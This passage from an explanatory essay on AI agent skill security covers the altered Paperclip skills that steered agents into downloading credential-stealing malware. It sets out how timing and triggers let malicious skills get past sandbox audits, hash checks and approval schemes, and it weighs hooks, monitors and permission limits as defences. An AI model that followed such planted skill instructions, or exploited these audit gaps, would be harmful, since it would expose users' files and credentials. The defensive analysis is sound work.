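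The same account also published two ordinary Python packages containing the malware. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed available for about three weeks after the account altered them.

An auditor who ran the skills before 11 July would have tested copies of legitimate instructions. A run after that date could easily have missed the change as well because, under the skills' instructions, the agent would open the setup document only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. If the sandbox had provided a working imitation of Paperclip, the agent would have had no reason to open the document. Some skills also referred the agent to a neighbouring skill for setup, which would be missing from a sandbox that enables only one skill at a time.

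Zenity Labs spotted the campaign late on 1 August while analysing a large batch of skills. Its sandbox runs captured the attacker's server delivering the malware, and it dates the deliveries it observed to between 16 and 21 July. Zenity has a commercial interest in this kind of testing, but the captured deliveries support its case for running skills. The campaign's dates also show that the result of a run can depend on when it takes place.

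### Hashes and repeated tests

One way to handle these cases is to attach each verdict to a hash of the package and a record of the configuration the auditor tested. The harness recalculates the hash before loading the skill, and the verdict no longer applies if the hash has changed. This check would have cancelled any clean verdict on the altered Paperclip skills on 11 July.

How well this works depends on what the hash covers. Between 6 and 11 July, the surrounding repository contained malicious code while the skills' setup documents were clean, so a hash of a skill's folder alone could still have matched. In the AIR case, the package never changed, so the hash would have matched throughout.

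An auditor can cover outside content by also recording a hash of every page and program that the agent fetches during the test. The harness can then block any later download that doesn't match. This is practical for an installer with a fixed version number, but documentation pages change often for good reasons, so most mismatches would be false alarms. A publisher could avoid these by including a copy of the documentation in the package.

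The Hacker News recommends pinning each skill to a specific version and checking it again when anything changes. But users of a pinned version don't get security fixes until someone has tested the new one.

Outside content can change without notice, so auditors also need to repeat tests on a schedule. With weekly tests, a harmful change would go untested for three and a half days on average. By the earlier estimate, SkillSentry needs 332 hours to test 10,000 skills, so two machines running continuously could test them all every week. This would cost a registry little, although each test would still show only what the outside server's operator chose to send to the sandbox that day.

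A later finding also has to reach people who already have the skill. Vercel and Microsoft removed the Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* says users must delete installed copies themselves. A harness could block those copies automatically if it checked whether a skill's verdict had been withdrawn each time it loaded the skill.

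### Monitoring during use

A monitor on the user's machine observes the actual model, files and outside content, so it doesn't depend on how closely a test resembles real use. Claude Code and Codex have hooks, which let another program inspect an action before the harness carries it out.

An agent that uses a skill correctly once can still fail on the same request later. Lu, Huang and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Code completed an economic calculation correctly with a skill, but in later runs of the identical request sometimes skipped a required step and got the wrong answer. Their monitor, SkillSentry (not the decoy-based system of the same name), uses hooks to check whether an agent follows a skill's steps. Across 15 skills, it raised the average success rate by 24.1%. It's designed to prevent mistakes rather than theft, but a security monitor can inspect actions at the same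 points.

*RuntimeTickets* (2026) describes a monitor that decides whether to allow each outgoing transfer. The monitor is meant partly to stop harmful transfers to servers on a general list of approved addresses. For instance, if the file organiser's review service were on such a list, the list would not stop the skill from sending it login details. The paper evaluates both monitors and scanners by how many malicious skills they let through and how many benign ones they block.

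Those measures matter as much during use as in a registry. A monitor that blocks too much interrupts people's work, and they may switch it off. Any monitor also has less evidence than a sandbox auditor, because it can't pause the user's task to check what the agent would have done without the skill, or let a suspicious upload finish to confirm what it was. The auditor can do both because the files in a sandbox are fake.

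### When a person has to approve an action

A harness can also ask the user to approve each risky action. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that people who get too many of these requests approve them without thinking. He proposes making the number of requests depend on how thoroughly someone has checked the skill.

Metere calls an action reversible if the harness can restore the previous state by itself, as with a file change that it holds in memory until the change is confirmed. Sending an email, making a payment and deleting a file on someone else's server are irreversible. Each skill has one of four verification levels.

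| Level | What someone has established | When a person is asked about an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing about its behaviour | Always |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer confirms that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | Only outside the declared capabilities |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a hostile test | Only outside the declared capabilities |
| Formal | A proof shows that it stays within them | Only outside the declared capabilities |

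The harness logs every action at all four levels. At the "tested" and "formal" levels, it also keeps comparing the log with what has changed on the computer, and ends the session if they don't match. A "tested" verdict applies to a single hash, so changing the skill cancels it. The agent can't alter a loaded skill without approval, and an altered skill needs a new check before the next session. These rules would stop most of the two-session attacks that Ning and colleagues tested, if the harness enforced them and users didn't approve the changes.

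The hostile test works as follows. Several agents with instructions to delete or alter files act on a collection of documents for a fixed number of rounds. Let D be the changes that actually occurred and S the irreversible actions that the log lists as approved and completed. The skill passes if

D = S

when each change is described by its operation and its target. An unexplained change would mean that something bypassed the approval step, and a log entry without a change would mean that the log is wrong.

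Metere tested this comparison in 27,000 simulated runs, some with deliberate faults, and it made no errors. But each fault was of a kind that makes D and S differ by definition, so the result shows less than it seems to. He acknowledges that the comparison does not check the content of a change. A skill could write false figures to a file it had permission to edit, or read private data and secretly send it out, and D would still equal S.

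The hostile test is therefore mainly a test of the harness. It doesn't look for the skill's own triggers, so the formatter could reach the "tested" level if none of the documents contained tracked changes. The harness would then let it carry out its declared irreversible actions without anyone's approval. A misleading clean result does more damage under this system than under one that always requires approval, because users lose that protection.

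If AIR's skill had declared that it would run programs and contact the documentation site, and had passed the test before the swap, its hash would still have matched afterwards. The harness could then have downloaded and run the new script without asking for approval. A safer version of the scheme would either reduce approval requests only for tested skills that don't fetch outside instructions or programs, or still require approval for those downloads.

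### Limiting what a skill can reach

All of these measures try to detect harmful behaviour before or while it happens. Restricting the agent's permissions limits the damage even if detection fails. This works with any model and any trigger, as long as the harness enforces the restrictions. Without them, a malicious skill can use everything the agent can reach, as Unit 42 found in OpenClaw.

Restrictions on the agent could have limited the harm from the Paperclip malware. On a Mac or Linux computer, the malware looked for 127 files and settings, 71 in the user's home folder and 56 in the current project. Letting the agent read only the project folder would have protected the home folder files but not the project files, which include those where developers commonly store passwords. Also letting it contact only approved servers would have prevented it from downloading the malware, unless someone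 had approved the attacker's address.

Metere recommends that a harness deny every network connection, file change and tool call that isn't on a list of permitted ones. However, many useful skills need broad permissions. A skill that deploys a website needs a cloud account and network access, and Firmis Labs, a company that scans skills, points out that some security tools have a good reason to read access keys. Users whose skills stop working will probably grant whatever permissions the skills request.

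*SkillSafetyBench* also classifies 136 successful attacks by the primary factor in the agent's set-up. In 94 cases, this was a failure to keep trusted instructions separate from other text, and in only 11 it was broad permissions. This is a reason to doubt that permissions are the main problem, but limiting them can still prevent harm when an attack has another primary cause. An agent that mistakes an attacker's text for its user's wishes still can't send a password it has no access to.

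Many broad permissions can also be narrowed without making the skill useless. The website skill could use an access key that works for one site and expires after an hour. The formatter could read a copy of the draft in an otherwise empty folder. Both skills could still misuse the access they keep; the website skill, for example, could deface that one site.

An auditor can use a skill's permissions to help decide how much testing it needs. If the formatter has no network access and works on a copy of one document, even a violation rate of 13.9% would do little more than spoil some copies, so 20 clean runs may be enough. For a skill that can make payments, the 1% limit after 300 clean runs could still be far too high, so its users have more reason to insist on approving each payment.
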